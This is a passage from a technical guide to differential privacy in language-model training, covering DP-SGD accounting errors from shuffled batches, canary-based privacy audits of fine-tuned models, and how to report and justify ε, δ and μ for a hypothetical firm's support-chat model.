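*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the lower bound to several passes. It distinguishes code that shuffles once and keeps the order from code that reshuffles before every pass. Its formula, evaluated at the firm's settings, gives the first of the two shuffling rows below. If the order never changes, the same batch stands out in all ten passes, and the hint that was faint in one pass becomes clear.

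| How the code forms batches | ε of the firm's run at σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| Independent draws (Poisson) | 2.1 |
| One shuffle, same order in every pass | 19.4 |
| New shuffle before every pass | Between 4.6 and 19.4 |
| No shuffle | 19.4 |

The lower bound of 4.6 is for a single pass. Nine more passes cannot reduce what an attacker learns, so ε for all ten is at least as high and probably a good deal higher. The standard proof uses only the clipping and the noise, and no proof of that kind can give an ε below 4.6 for a shuffled run, so a better theorem of the same kind could not justify the firm's ε of 2.

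Real messages never have gradients that all point the same way, so the firm's actual model may well leak less. But a claim defended on those grounds rests on an assumption about the data, which differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What attacks on shuffled training found

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) used attacks to measure the gap. It took 101 combinations of σ, batches per pass and passes from two well-known papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models, and for each ran a simplified version of DP-SGD in which the attacker controls every gradient. In about two thirds of the settings, the measured ε was well above the published one. These are the largest gaps for the four language datasets, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

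| Dataset | σ | Batches per pass | Passes | Published ε | Measured ε, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.87 | 195 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat (conversations) | 0.82 | 254 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The MNLI figure is more than four times the published one. The language-model paper did not mention shuffling, but Annamalai and colleagues found that its code used PyTorch's ordinary data loader. The SST-2 row is closest to the firm's run.

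The measurements behind these rows used only the developers' settings and no language model, so they do not show that anyone extracted reviews or conversations from the models. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked real (small) classifiers, the result depended on how much the attacker controlled. At a batch size of 100, an attacker who could choose one gradient in each batch did nearly as well as the all-powerful one, reaching an ε of 3.46 where the claim was 1. At a batch size of 1,000, the same attack reached only 0.96. An attacker who could choose only the target's own gradient never exceeded the claimed ε. So the published ε values are wrong as guarantees, but there is little evidence so far that ordinary attackers benefit.

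With enough trials, the attacks on the simplified mechanism matched the lower bounds of Chua and colleagues and never exceeded them. These results fit their conjecture that their example is the worst case for shuffling. If someone proves the conjecture, accountants could report an exact ε for shuffled training.

Some code does not shuffle properly. Data loaders for large datasets often shuffle only within a buffer. With 10,000 records, a buffer of 1,000 and a claimed ε of 0.2, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 1.12, compared with 0.31 for a full shuffle. Other code forms the batches first and then shuffles their order, so the same records always stay in the same batch. For this variant they measured an ε of 1.86, again for a claimed 0.2. They found this order of operations in about 290 public files on GitHub, compared with 10,800 that shuffled first. Most of that code has nothing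 to do with privacy, but people often build private training on top of ordinary training code.

### Whether Poisson sampling costs accuracy

Developers would have a reason to resist Poisson sampling if it made models much worse, and a result from Igamberdiev and colleagues seems to show that it does. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a multilingual text model, for translation with DP-SGD, using either shuffled or Poisson-sampled batches. On 4.5 million German–English sentence pairs at ε = 1, the shuffled model scored 19.83 on BLEU and the Poisson model 2.35, compared with 36.2 without privacy. On two much smaller datasets, of business conversations and clinical cases, the type of batch made almost no difference, probably because every private model did badly.

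They suggest that Poisson sampling may use some sentences too often and others too rarely, or that it simply needed more tuning. The second explanation looks more likely, because two later comparisons found no such drop in performance. Chua, Kumar and colleagues trained models to predict clicks on 46 million advertisements and found that shuffling and Poisson sampling performed about equally at the same σ. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, trained a text classifier with 136 million parameters on news articles. After 25 passes over the training data at the same noise level, it was 82.6% accurate with shuffling and 82.7% with Poisson sampling.

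Poisson sampling leaves about 37% of records unused in a single pass. After ten passes in the firm's run, only about 4 of its 100,000 messages would have gone unused.

Comparing shuffling with Poisson sampling at equal σ favors shuffling, because the shuffled run then has the larger ε. When Chua, Kumar and colleagues gave the shuffled runs at least the extra noise that their lower bound requires, shuffling did worse than Poisson sampling at small ε and slightly better at large ε.

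### Two smaller accounting errors

Some researchers have used one accountant for both Poisson sampling and fixed-size batches drawn at random at every step, because the two methods seem similar. But fixed-size batches, like a divisor that reveals the batch size, require twice the noise. Lebeda and colleagues calculated ε without the extra noise. With σ = 0.8, q = 0.001, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is 0.96 for Poisson batches and 15.26 for fixed-size ones. Raising δ to 10⁻⁴ still leaves the fixed-size ε at 10.62. In the firm's run, fixed-size batches would mean an ε of about 15.

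The other error concerns the requirement that the definition hold both when a record is added to the dataset and when one is removed. For a single sampled step, the same one of these two directions gives the worst case at every ε. Some accountants relied on the assumption that this direction also gives the worst case over many steps, but Lebeda and colleagues give a small counterexample.

Suppose a procedure outputs a single bit. If its batch contains a special record, the bit is 1 with probability 3/4. Otherwise, the bit is 0 with probability 3/4. When the dataset contains the record, the record enters the batch half the time, so both outputs have probability 1/2. After two runs, the outputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 each have probability 1/4 with the record in the dataset. Without it, they have probabilities 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The table gives the smallest δ for each direction after two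 runs.

| e^ε | δ, bounding outputs without the record by those with it | δ, bounding outputs with the record by those without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 0.229 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

The worse direction changes with ε. At e^ε = 4/3, an accountant that followed only the second direction, the worse one for a single run, would report a δ of 0.167 when the true value is 0.229. An accountant can avoid this error by composing each direction separately and taking the larger result, as Google's accounting library does. For Gaussian noise, Lebeda and colleagues searched a wide range of settings, found no case where the worse direction changes, and conjecture that none exists. The firm's figure is therefore probably free of this error, whichever accountant the firm used.

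### The least noise that can work

Correct accounting also shows how little noise is too little. Ertan and van Dijk study one pass over the data in M steps, with an attacker who sees every noisy gradient. Their measure of leakage, κ, is the greatest distance between the attacker's achievable error rates and the line that represents random guessing. They prove that, with shuffling, either

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

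The proof uses a simple attack based only on the largest of the M noisy numbers. The largest of M draws of pure noise is typically around √(2 ln M) standard deviations above zero. If the message shifts one number by more than this, that number stands out.

The firm has 100 steps per pass, so the threshold is σ = 0.33. If σ is lower, some attacker can achieve false positive and false negative rates that sum to 0.57 or less, compared with 1 for random guessing. Poisson sampling has the same threshold, but the bound on the sum rises to 0.73 because in about 37% of passes the message never enters a batch and leaks nothing.

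The threshold falls very slowly as datasets grow, and is still 0.17 with 23 million steps per pass. It is also only a minimum, and noise at that level is far too little for an acceptably small ε. For the news classifier at a batch size of 128, the threshold is σ = 0.27, and the shuffling accountant of Chua, Kumar and colleagues gives an ε of at least 22.1 after one pass and at least 249.8 after 25. Even this little noise cut accuracy from 91.4% to 82.6%.

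Ertan and van Dijk conclude that DP-SGD cannot combine strong privacy with high accuracy under the standard worst-case attacker. Their theorem covers only noise, and the loss of accuracy comes from their experiments. Fine-tuning a large pre-trained model is an easier case, and the LoRA models of Yu and colleagues lost only about three points at ε = 6.7. The firm's σ of 1 is three times the threshold. The theorem is more useful for checking a claim that combines a σ of 0.2 or 0.3 with a small ε, because such a claim almost certainly contains a mistake.

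### Repairing a claim based on shuffling

If the firm has shuffled its data and cannot retrain, its only proven ε is 19.4. It can also report the Poisson figure of 2.1 for comparison with papers that made the same substitution, but it should say that this figure is not a guarantee for the model it released. It should not present the two as a range, because that would imply that the true ε might be 2.1.

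The firm could retrain with the same batches and more noise, but this would be expensive. Without privacy amplification from sampling, it would need a σ of about 7 to prove ε = 2, or a σ of about 2 to prove ε = 8.

Retraining with real Poisson sampling keeps σ at about 1 and is easy for the firm. Its 100,000 messages fit in memory, so it can use the loader in Opacus. The firm already has to retrain because of its near-duplicates, and can change the loader at the same time.

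For datasets too large for memory, Chua, Kumar and colleagues describe a method that many machines can carry out in parallel. Each record independently picks the batches it will join, and a second stage gathers the records for each batch. To keep every batch the same size, the software pads small ones with dummy records of zero weight and cuts large ones down to a maximum B. Cutting departs slightly from Poisson sampling, so it adds a term to δ, which is at most

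k · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[a batch exceeds B].

With an expected batch of 1,000 messages, a maximum of 1,300 makes this term negligible for the firm but requires about 30% more computation per step.

Newer sampling schemes are designed to keep the regularity of shuffling without its leak. In balls-and-bins sampling, each record goes into exactly one randomly chosen batch per pass, independently of the others, so the other records' batches do not reveal the target record's batch. Random allocation generalises this to several batches per record. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) derives explicit bounds for it, which a developer can use to find the noise needed for a privacy target. Ertan and van Dijk note that such schemes can match or beat Poisson sampling, though their limit on σ also applies to balls-and-bins.

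DP-FTRL, the method behind the Gboard models, does not rely on sampling to lower ε and reduces noise in another way. The weights after k steps depend on the sum of the first k gradients. DP-SGD adds fresh noise to every gradient, so the noise in that sum keeps growing. The version of DP-FTRL that Kairouz and colleagues introduced in 2021 instead adds noise to sums over blocks of steps. The blocks form a tree of single steps, pairs, groups of four, and so on up to the whole run, so any running total is the sum of a few noisy blocks.

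With 1,024 steps, each gradient enters 11 blocks. To match the protection that DP-SGD with σ = 1 and no credit for sampling gives a record used once, each block needs noise with a standard deviation of √11. But a running total over fewer than 1,024 steps combines at most 10 blocks, so its noise has a standard deviation of at most √110, or about 10.5, compared with up to about 32 under DP-SGD. Later versions reduce the error further by optimising the correlations between the noise in different steps.

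DP-FTRL can use ordinary fixed batches, but its guarantee depends on how often each record is used and how many steps separate its uses, and the training code must enforce both. Earlier comparisons often found DP-FTRL less accurate than DP-SGD at small ε, but Chua and colleagues point out that some of them trained DP-SGD on shuffled batches while calculating ε as if they had used Poisson sampling, and that a correct calculation might reverse those results. Poisson sampling is simpler for the firm because all its data is on one server, whereas Google's was spread across phones.

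## Testing a claim by attacking the training

The ε computed by a privacy accountant holds only if the training code meets the accountant's assumptions, and most readers of a claim never see the code. A privacy audit tests the claim by attacking the training procedure, measuring how often the attack succeeds and calculating the smallest ε that would allow that success rate. This gives a lower limit on leakage, whereas the accountant's ε is an upper limit, so the claim is false if the audit's ε is higher.

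### From error rates to a lower bound on ε

To audit its ε of 2 by the basic method, the firm would take these steps.

1. Write a test record, known as a canary, such as an invented message with an account number that occurs nowhere else.
2. Train many models on the support messages plus the canary, and equally many on the support messages alone.
3. Score each model by how much more probable the canary is under the fine-tuned model than under the base model.
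4. Pick a threshold, and guess that every model scoring above it trained on the canary.
5. Count the correct detections and the false positives, and convert the two rates into ε.

For the last step, the auditor rearranges the definition, which says that the detection rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ:

ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false positive rate).

Suppose the firm trains 1,000 models, and the attack flags 150 of the 500 trained with the canary and 15 of the 500 trained without it. The detection rate is 30% and the false positive rate is 3%, which gives an estimate for ε of ln(0.30/0.03), or 2.3. This is above the claimed 2, but the counts could be partly due to chance. The auditor therefore replaces each rate with the least favourable value consistent with the counts, usually taken from a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions.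 At 95% confidence overall, the detection rate could be as low as 26% and the false positive rate as high as 4.9%. The lower bound on ε is then ln(0.26/0.049), or 1.7, which is below 2, so the audit does not refute the claim.

| Models trained | Flagged, with canary | Flagged, without canary | ε from the raw rates | ε at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 of 500 | 15 of 500 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
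| 10,000 | 1,500 of 5,000 | 150 of 5,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

With ten times as many models and the same rates, the audit refutes the claim.

The auditor can get more from the smaller experiment if the firm has published its noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps. These imply a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and at ε = 1 the firm's δ is well below 0.01. The detection rate should therefore be at most 2.72 × 4.9% + 1%, or about 14%, but it was at least 26% in the experiment with 1,000 models. This would show that the firm's accounting does not describe its code, though it would not rule out ε = 2. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* compared auditing the whole curve with auditing a single pair, using code with a claimed ε of 1.27. Auditing the curve exposed a version whose true ε was 1.57, while auditing the single pair missed a version whose true ε was 2.17.

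### Why a low result proves nothing

One successful attack on one pair of neighbouring datasets refutes a claim, because the definition covers every attack and every pair. Tramèr and colleagues trained 200,000 models to refute a claimed ε of 0.21, but they note that 1,000 would have been enough to reject it at 99% confidence.

An audit result below the claimed ε shows only that this attack, with this canary, did not succeed more often than the claim allows. The confidence level accounts for chance variation in the counts, but not for the possibility that somebody has a better attack. Annamalai and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write, in their guide to auditing, that if an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, clients can be assured at some level of confidence that the code satisfies it.

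Some audits use too few models to refute the claimed ε, however well the attack works. With 200 models trained with the target data and 200 without it, even an attacker who never makes a mistake can establish an ε of only about 4 at 95% confidence. With 10,000 of each, the limit is still just under 8. Modi and colleagues point out that this limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so auditing a large ε takes an enormous number of training runs.

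### A check for mechanisms that are cheap to run

An attack is easy to repeat when the mechanism adds noise to a single text instead of training a model. *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* (Habernal, 2022) proposes a test for systems that turn a text into a list of numbers and add noise to the list. The attacker sees a noisy version of either a list of zeros or a list of ones, the two inputs that are farthest apart. The attacker rounds each entry to 0 or 1 and guesses the input by majority vote. Habernal ran each mechanism 10 million times on each input, for lists of up to 128 numbers, and computed the privacy loss from how often the attacker was right.

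The ordinary Laplace mechanism, which adds noise from a sharply peaked distribution, stayed within its ε for every list length. ADePT, a system that rewrites texts, exceeded its ε because its developers had miscalculated the sensitivity, and its loss grew rapidly with the length of the list. For a list of two numbers and a claimed ε of 0.1, the measured loss was 0.195. An ε of 0.1 lets the attacker be right at most 52.5% of the time, and a loss of 0.195 corresponds to about 55%. A thousand runs could easily be too few to detect that difference, but the measured loss varied by only 0.0008 over 100 repetitions of the full experiment. A third system, DPText, had an infinite loss because it sampled its noise incorrectly.

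Habernal plotted the measured privacy loss against the claimed ε. A measured loss above the claimed ε almost certainly means a violation, but a lower one doesn't show that the claim holds, because the attack may just be weak.

### Planting records in a language model

Few developers can train a language model thousands of times. In 2023 Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed an audit that needs a single training run. The auditor writes many canaries and tosses a coin to decide whether each one goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries went in, starting with the clearest cases, and may abstain on the rest. If δ is 0, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), so too many correct guesses contradict the claimed ε. With 100 guesses and 95% confidence, 81 correct guesses show that ε is at least 1, and 94 show that it is at least 2. If all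 100 are correct, they show that ε is at least about 3.5.

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to fine-tuned language models. They argue that earlier audits found little leakage because developers planted the wrong canaries, usually strings of random tokens. Each of their own canaries is a passage of text followed by one secret token, which they chose in several ways. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for three of their ten models, fine-tuned without differential privacy on PersonaChat conversations.

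| Secret token | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.4% | 4.2% | 44.2% |
| One of the rarest in the data | 11.4% | 15.0% | 49.6% |
| Unlikely to follow the token before it | 20.2% | 19.2% | 52.4% |
| Newly added to the vocabulary | 42.4% | 49.6% | 28.2% |

A new token works well because a model has a separate row of weights for each token, and nothing else in the data trains the new row. Steinke and colleagues used a similar method when they audited Gemma 2, whose vocabulary contains many tokens that never occur in PersonaChat. The results are sensitive to training settings. Llama's 28.2% rose to 54.6% with a higher learning rate, and Qwen's 49.6% fell to 13.2% when training covered the whole text instead of only the secret token.

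Panda and colleagues then audited GPT-2 small after DP-SGD training with a proved ε of 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They wrote 1,000 canaries, trained on half of them, and made 100 guesses about which had been used, based only on the final model's probabilities. Averaged over two datasets, each with and without LoRA, the audited ε was 0.97 for canaries with new tokens and 0.09 for canaries with random tokens, at 95% confidence. The highest result with new tokens was 1.24. They report that no earlier audit of a language model had found any leakage with an attacker this restricted.

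The audit provides little evidence about whether the proved ε of 4 was correct. Panda and colleagues calculate that their method can report at most 2.99 with 100 guesses at 99% confidence, so no result under those conditions could have refuted the claim. Their main setting also favoured the attacker, because each planted canary entered about 100 batches. With a sampling rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, as in the firm's run, the audited ε dropped to 0.43. The firm should therefore expect an audited ε near zero, even if its code contains a moderate error.

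Audits catch serious errors more easily. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* describes an audit that needs only one training run and applies it to code that divides gradients by the batch size before clipping them. With access to the training steps, this audit detected the error at every ε tested, while an earlier method detected it only when the claimed ε was small.

Canaries also keep improving. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used a language model to write canaries that read like strange emails, setting a high temperature to make unlikely words more common. They planted 3,000 of these in the Enron email collection, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on it with LoRA, and compared them with 3,000 they had held back. When the model was trained without DP, membership tests detected these canaries more easily than strings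 of random tokens, which LoRA may have too little capacity to learn. With DP, they revealed leakage in cases where every other type of canary gave no significant signal.

Such canaries contain nothing private, so developers can read them and plant several copies without exposing anyone. Mitchell and colleagues mostly planted ten copies of each, which measures the leakage of a group of ten records. The firm could likewise invent customers who each wrote 30 messages and measure how well an attacker detects them, which it cannot learn from its per-message ε. It could not divide the result by 30 to obtain an ε for one message, because group privacy does not convert a group's ε into one for a single record.

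### The same ε with very different leakage

Customers may care more about whether the model will repeat a phone number than about membership. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with the same (ε, δ) are equally likely to do so. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 33,000 Enron emails and Llama-2 on TOFU, a set of invented author profiles, using LoRA and values of ε from 1 to 16. For each ε they varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, with up to 60 combinations per setting, and adjusted the noise to keep ε the same. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting text, so that a model could not look private just because it had learned nothing.

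The email test looked for the shortest prompt that made the model produce a secret, such as an employee's contact details, and compared its length with the secret's. The profile test asked the model which genre each author writes in. At ε = 8, some 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models gave the right genre for more than 80% of authors, while others had learned very little. Results varied more with larger models, larger datasets and higher ε.

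Leakage increased when Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the number of training steps or the batch size. In a regression on 92 GPT-2 models at ε = 4, the learning rate had the largest effect and the batch size the smallest. The learning rate does not enter the calculation of ε, but an attacker who sees only the final model may learn more when each step moves the weights further. Developers who tune for accuracy at a fixed ε tend to raise all three settings, so they may increase leakage while reporting the same ε.

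None of this violates differential privacy, because ε only sets an upper limit on leakage. The 80% result is also partly due to paraphrasing. Hu and colleagues got it on profiles they had enlarged fourfold with paraphrases, so several records carried each author's genre, while ε = 8 applied to one record. They also shuffled their batches but calculated ε for Poisson sampling, so the true guarantees may differ across settings.

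Their comparison with auditing is harder to dismiss. They ran Panda and colleagues' audit on their models and found that the audited ε was almost unrelated to the leakage of secrets (rank correlation −0.13) and much more closely related to how well the model had learned its task. A developer therefore cannot use a low audited ε as evidence that a model won't leak secrets. A regulator who finds one model safe at ε = 8 also cannot approve every model with a smaller ε on that basis. The firm should search its finished model for the kinds of details that its customers actually send, and report that test separately from ε.

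### Are the proofs pessimistic or the attacks weak?

Panda and colleagues proved an ε of 4 and measured about 1. Developers hope that the proofs overstate the privacy loss, because useful models often need an ε of 8 or more, which guarantees little on its own. Modi and colleagues start from this hope, but note that earlier audits of DP-SGD gave it little support, because the audited ε came within about 30% of the proved one under several threat models.

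They also show that many of those audits relied on two shortcuts that raise the audited figure. One is to try many thresholds and report the best result from the same models, as if the auditor had chosen it in advance. The other is to assume that the attacker's error rates follow the curve of a single Gaussian release, which lets the auditor calculate μ from one pair of rates and convert it to ε at a tiny δ. In the firm's example, this assumption would raise the lower bound from 1.7 to about 5.

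The Gaussian assumption fails in general for Poisson sampling. Modi and colleagues prove this using a dataset of one record that enters the batch half the time. With the record in the dataset, the output follows an even mixture of bell curves centred at 0 and 1, and without it, the output follows the curve at 0 alone. Every output is therefore at least half as likely with the record as without it, whereas for two shifted bell curves that ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero. The assumption can also fail when the attacker sees only the final model.

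The shortcuts have a large effect. These figures from Modi and colleagues are for a classifier of handwritten digits whose proved ε is 10, with a blank image as the canary.

| How the auditor calculated ε | 400 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts | 3.71 | 4.01 |
| Threshold chosen on the same models, no Gaussian assumption | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Threshold chosen on half the models and tested on the rest, no Gaussian assumption | 0.18 | 0.89 |

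Only the last row is a valid lower bound, so the gap between proved and audited ε is wider than many published audits suggest. Much of that gap comes from the small number of models, which makes it poor evidence that the proofs are loose.

Modi and colleagues' filter drops suspicious records and almost eliminated the leakage that audits could detect. The proved ε stays the same because the filter judges each record only by that record and the already noisy model. Modi and colleagues suggest that either the filtered training leaks less than anyone can prove or current audits miss some of the leakage. Their stronger attack supports the second explanation, at least for attackers who can choose gradients. They planted two groups of gradients, 1,100 in all, that cancel each other until the filter removes one group. The measured ε for the whole set was 4.43 without the filter and 27.26 with it.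 They could not reproduce this attack with ordinary inputs.

Better canaries have repeatedly narrowed the gap between audited and proved ε without any change to the training, which shows that much of the gap came from weak attacks rather than loose proofs. Panda and colleagues raised the average audited ε from 0.09 to 0.97 by changing only the secret token. For image classifiers, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that optimising the canary images produced lower bounds several times higher than those of earlier canaries. Random canaries had given a lower bound below 0.5 at a proved ε of 8.

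Whether the proofs are pessimistic depends on the attacker. For an attacker who chooses gradients and sees every step, audits come close to the proved ε, so no better proof could lower it by much. For an attacker who can only query the finished model, the proofs probably are pessimistic, as Steinke and colleagues' linear estimate suggests, but nobody knows how much a better attack would narrow the gap between 1 and 4. The firm can promise its customers only the proved ε, and should use audits to look for mistakes in its code.

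### What an audit report should state

A reader needs to know what the auditor attacked and how strong the attack was. The report should identify the version of the code, the claimed ε and δ, the privacy unit and the neighbouring relation. It should describe the canaries and how many copies of each the auditor planted. It should say whether the attacker saw every step or only the final model, and whether the attacker could choose gradients or only texts. It should also give the number of models or guesses and the confidence level, and say whether the auditor chose the attack using separate models and whether the auditor assumed a Gaussian curve.

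Two more entries would prevent most misreadings. The first is the highest ε that the method could have reported. If that is below the claimed ε, the audit could not have refuted the claim. The second is a control, in which the auditor runs the same attack on a copy of the training code with a deliberate fault. If the attack misses that fault, its failure to find one in the real code is only weak evidence that the code is correct.

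For a one-run audit, the firm's report could read:

"We audited the training code behind our claim of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for adding or removing one message. We wrote 1,000 invented messages and tossed a coin for each to decide whether to include it once in the training data. An attacker who saw only the final model's probabilities made 100 guesses, and 61 were right. This gives a lower bound on ε of 0.1 at 95% confidence. If all 100 guesses had been right, the bound would have been about 3.5. We designed the attack on earlier runs and did not assume a Gaussian curve. On a copy of the code without noise, the same attack made 97 correct guesses, for a lower bound of 2.5. The audit can therefore detect missing noise, but it might not detect a smaller error, and it does not show that our ε is below 2."

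## Justifying the size of ε and δ

An audit can show that the firm's ε of 2 is wrong, but not that a correct ε of 2 is small enough. To justify the size of ε, the firm has to explain what an attacker could learn at that value and why its customers should accept the risk.

### What an attacker could learn

Suppose a debt collector thinks there is a 10% chance that the training data contains a certain message, in which a customer admits to an unpaid bill. The odds are 1 to 9. When the collector studies the model, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by how much more probable that model is with the message than without it. Differential privacy limits this factor to e^ε, so

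odds afterwards ≤ e^ε · odds before.

At ε = 2 the odds rise to at most 7.4 to 9, a 45% chance. At ε = 8 the collector could become 99.7% certain. The table gives the highest certainty an attacker can reach from three starting points, ignoring the rare exceptions that δ allows. The last column is e^ε · 0.01 + δ, the upper limit on the detection rate for an attacker who accepts 1% false positives.

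| ε | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Limit on detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 23% | 73% | 3% |
| 2 | 7% | 45% | 88% | 7% |
| 4 | 36% | 86% | 98% | 55% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% | none in practice |

Once ε exceeds 4.6, the upper limit on the detection rate is above 100% and so has no effect. Swapping the two datasets in the definition gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 it is still as high as 99.97%.

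The last column also applies to harms. If a lender uses the model to make decisions, the privacy guarantee covers each decision, because it is post-processing of the model. Suppose the lender would reject the customer with 1% probability if the message were not in the training data. With the message included, that probability is at most about 7% at ε = 2 but could be almost 100% at ε = 8.

All these figures are for one message. A customer who sent five has an ε somewhat above 10, so even the bottom row overstates that customer's protection.

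### Setting δ against the number of units

A mechanism that publishes one of n records at random always exposes somebody, yet it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, because replacing one record changes the output with probability 1/n. Developers therefore set δ well below 1/n, but they disagree about how far below. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule as o(1/n), which means that δ must shrink faster than 1/n as the dataset grows. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* uses n^−1.1. A much stricter rule of thumb, δ < 1/n², appears in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025).

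The answer also depends on the unit of privacy. The firm has 100,000 messages but only 5,000 customers.

| Rule | n = 100,000 messages | n = 5,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/n | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| n^−1.1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Below 1/n² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The firm's δ of 10⁻⁶ meets the first two rules for either unit and fails the third. A mechanism that published each message with probability 10⁻⁶ would expose 0.1 messages on average, which is uncomfortably high. DP-SGD does not fail in this way, however. Lowering δ to 10⁻¹⁰ would raise the firm's reported ε from 2 to between 3 and 4 without changing the model.

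If the firm switches to protecting whole customers, these rules allow a larger δ, but it should keep 10⁻⁶. With σ = 14, the customer-level run has ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and about 1.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so switching to the larger δ would make the same model look more private.

### Reporting μ or the whole curve

The ε values of different models are often not comparable because δ usually depends on the size of the dataset. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They want developers to report μ, the distance between the two bell curves that an attacker has to tell apart.

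To find μ, a numerical accountant first computes the trade-off curve, which gives the attacker's lowest possible false negative rate at each false positive rate. The developer then chooses the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve is at least as favourable to the attacker at every point. This μ can only overstate the privacy loss, unlike the central-limit approximation, which can understate it.

The trade-off curve limits detection much more tightly than a single (ε, δ) pair. For an image classifier with an ε of about 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the pair alone allows an attacker with 10% false positives to detect up to 99.95% of training records, while the curve allows at most 61%. The next table gives ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ and detection limits at 1% false positives, treating the whole run as one Gaussian release.

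| ε | μ | Limit from ε and δ | Limit from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 55% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 1.53 | none in practice | 21% |

μ also shows how often an attacker gets near the worst case. Suppose the debt collector's target is in the training data. At μ = 1.53, a typical training run would raise the collector's belief from 10% to about 26%, and about one run in 55 would raise it above 90%. At μ = 0.45, a typical run would raise it to 11%, and only about one in 80,000 would push it past 45%.

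A reader cannot safely convert the firm's (ε, δ) pair to μ. Gomez and colleagues prove that some mechanisms satisfy a given (ε, δ) pair but no finite μ, so the firm has to compute μ from its own accountant. It should also check how well the Gaussian curve fits. As a rule of thumb, the fit is close if σ is at least 2 and the run has at least 400 steps, assuming add-or-remove neighbours and actual Poisson sampling. The customer-level run (σ = 14) meets these conditions, but the message-level run (σ ≈ 1) does not. If the fit for the message-level run is poor, the firm should publish that run's whole privacy curve as a table.

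Cyffers (2025) argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that developers should use tighter definitions for their calculations but convert the result to (ε, δ), which everyone can compare. Cyffers thinks a slightly loose conversion does little harm because only the order of magnitude of ε matters. At ε = 8, however, the conversion turns a limit of 21% into no limit. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a study of the methods behind the 2020 US census, calls it a mistake to think that a single number is the only guarantee available. The firm can easily publish ε, δ and μ together.

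### The dispute over large ε

Some developers defend an ε of 8 or more by arguing that the proofs assume an unrealistic attacker. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that DP-SGD protects against somebody who holds the model's weights, while users of a deployed model see only its answers. Users of the firm's support chat also see only its answers, but the weights could leak, and nobody has proved a smaller ε for a language model that attackers can only query.

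Attacks also tend to find much less than the proofs allow. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, each between one and 50 times. They fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters with LoRA, then prompted each model with the text preceding each secret. Without privacy protection, Llama-3.2-1B completed 64% of the secrets that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the models produced a secret in 9,600 attempts. This protection is stronger than the theorem guarantees, because ε = 5 for one record guarantees almost nothing for 50 copies.

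Noor and colleagues used simple attacks, and they warn that extracting nothing does not prove extraction is impossible. The private models had also learned their ordinary tasks poorly, so they had little to leak.

Cyffers gives a mathematical reason why a large ε can still protect people. A survey that asks for a favourite emoji out of 3,790, and records the true answer 75% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, has an ε of about 9.3. A yes-or-no survey that records the truth equally often has an ε of only 1.1. The example is only partly reassuring, because the attacker ends up 75% certain in both surveys but learns more from the emoji survey, having started with a far smaller chance of guessing the answer.

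The same arithmetic gives a more useful bound for secrets that are hard to guess. If the replace-one ε is 8, an attacker who starts with a million equally likely candidates for an account number can become at most 0.3% certain of the right one. A large ε can therefore limit reconstruction of a long number but do almost nothing to hide whether someone's message was in the data.

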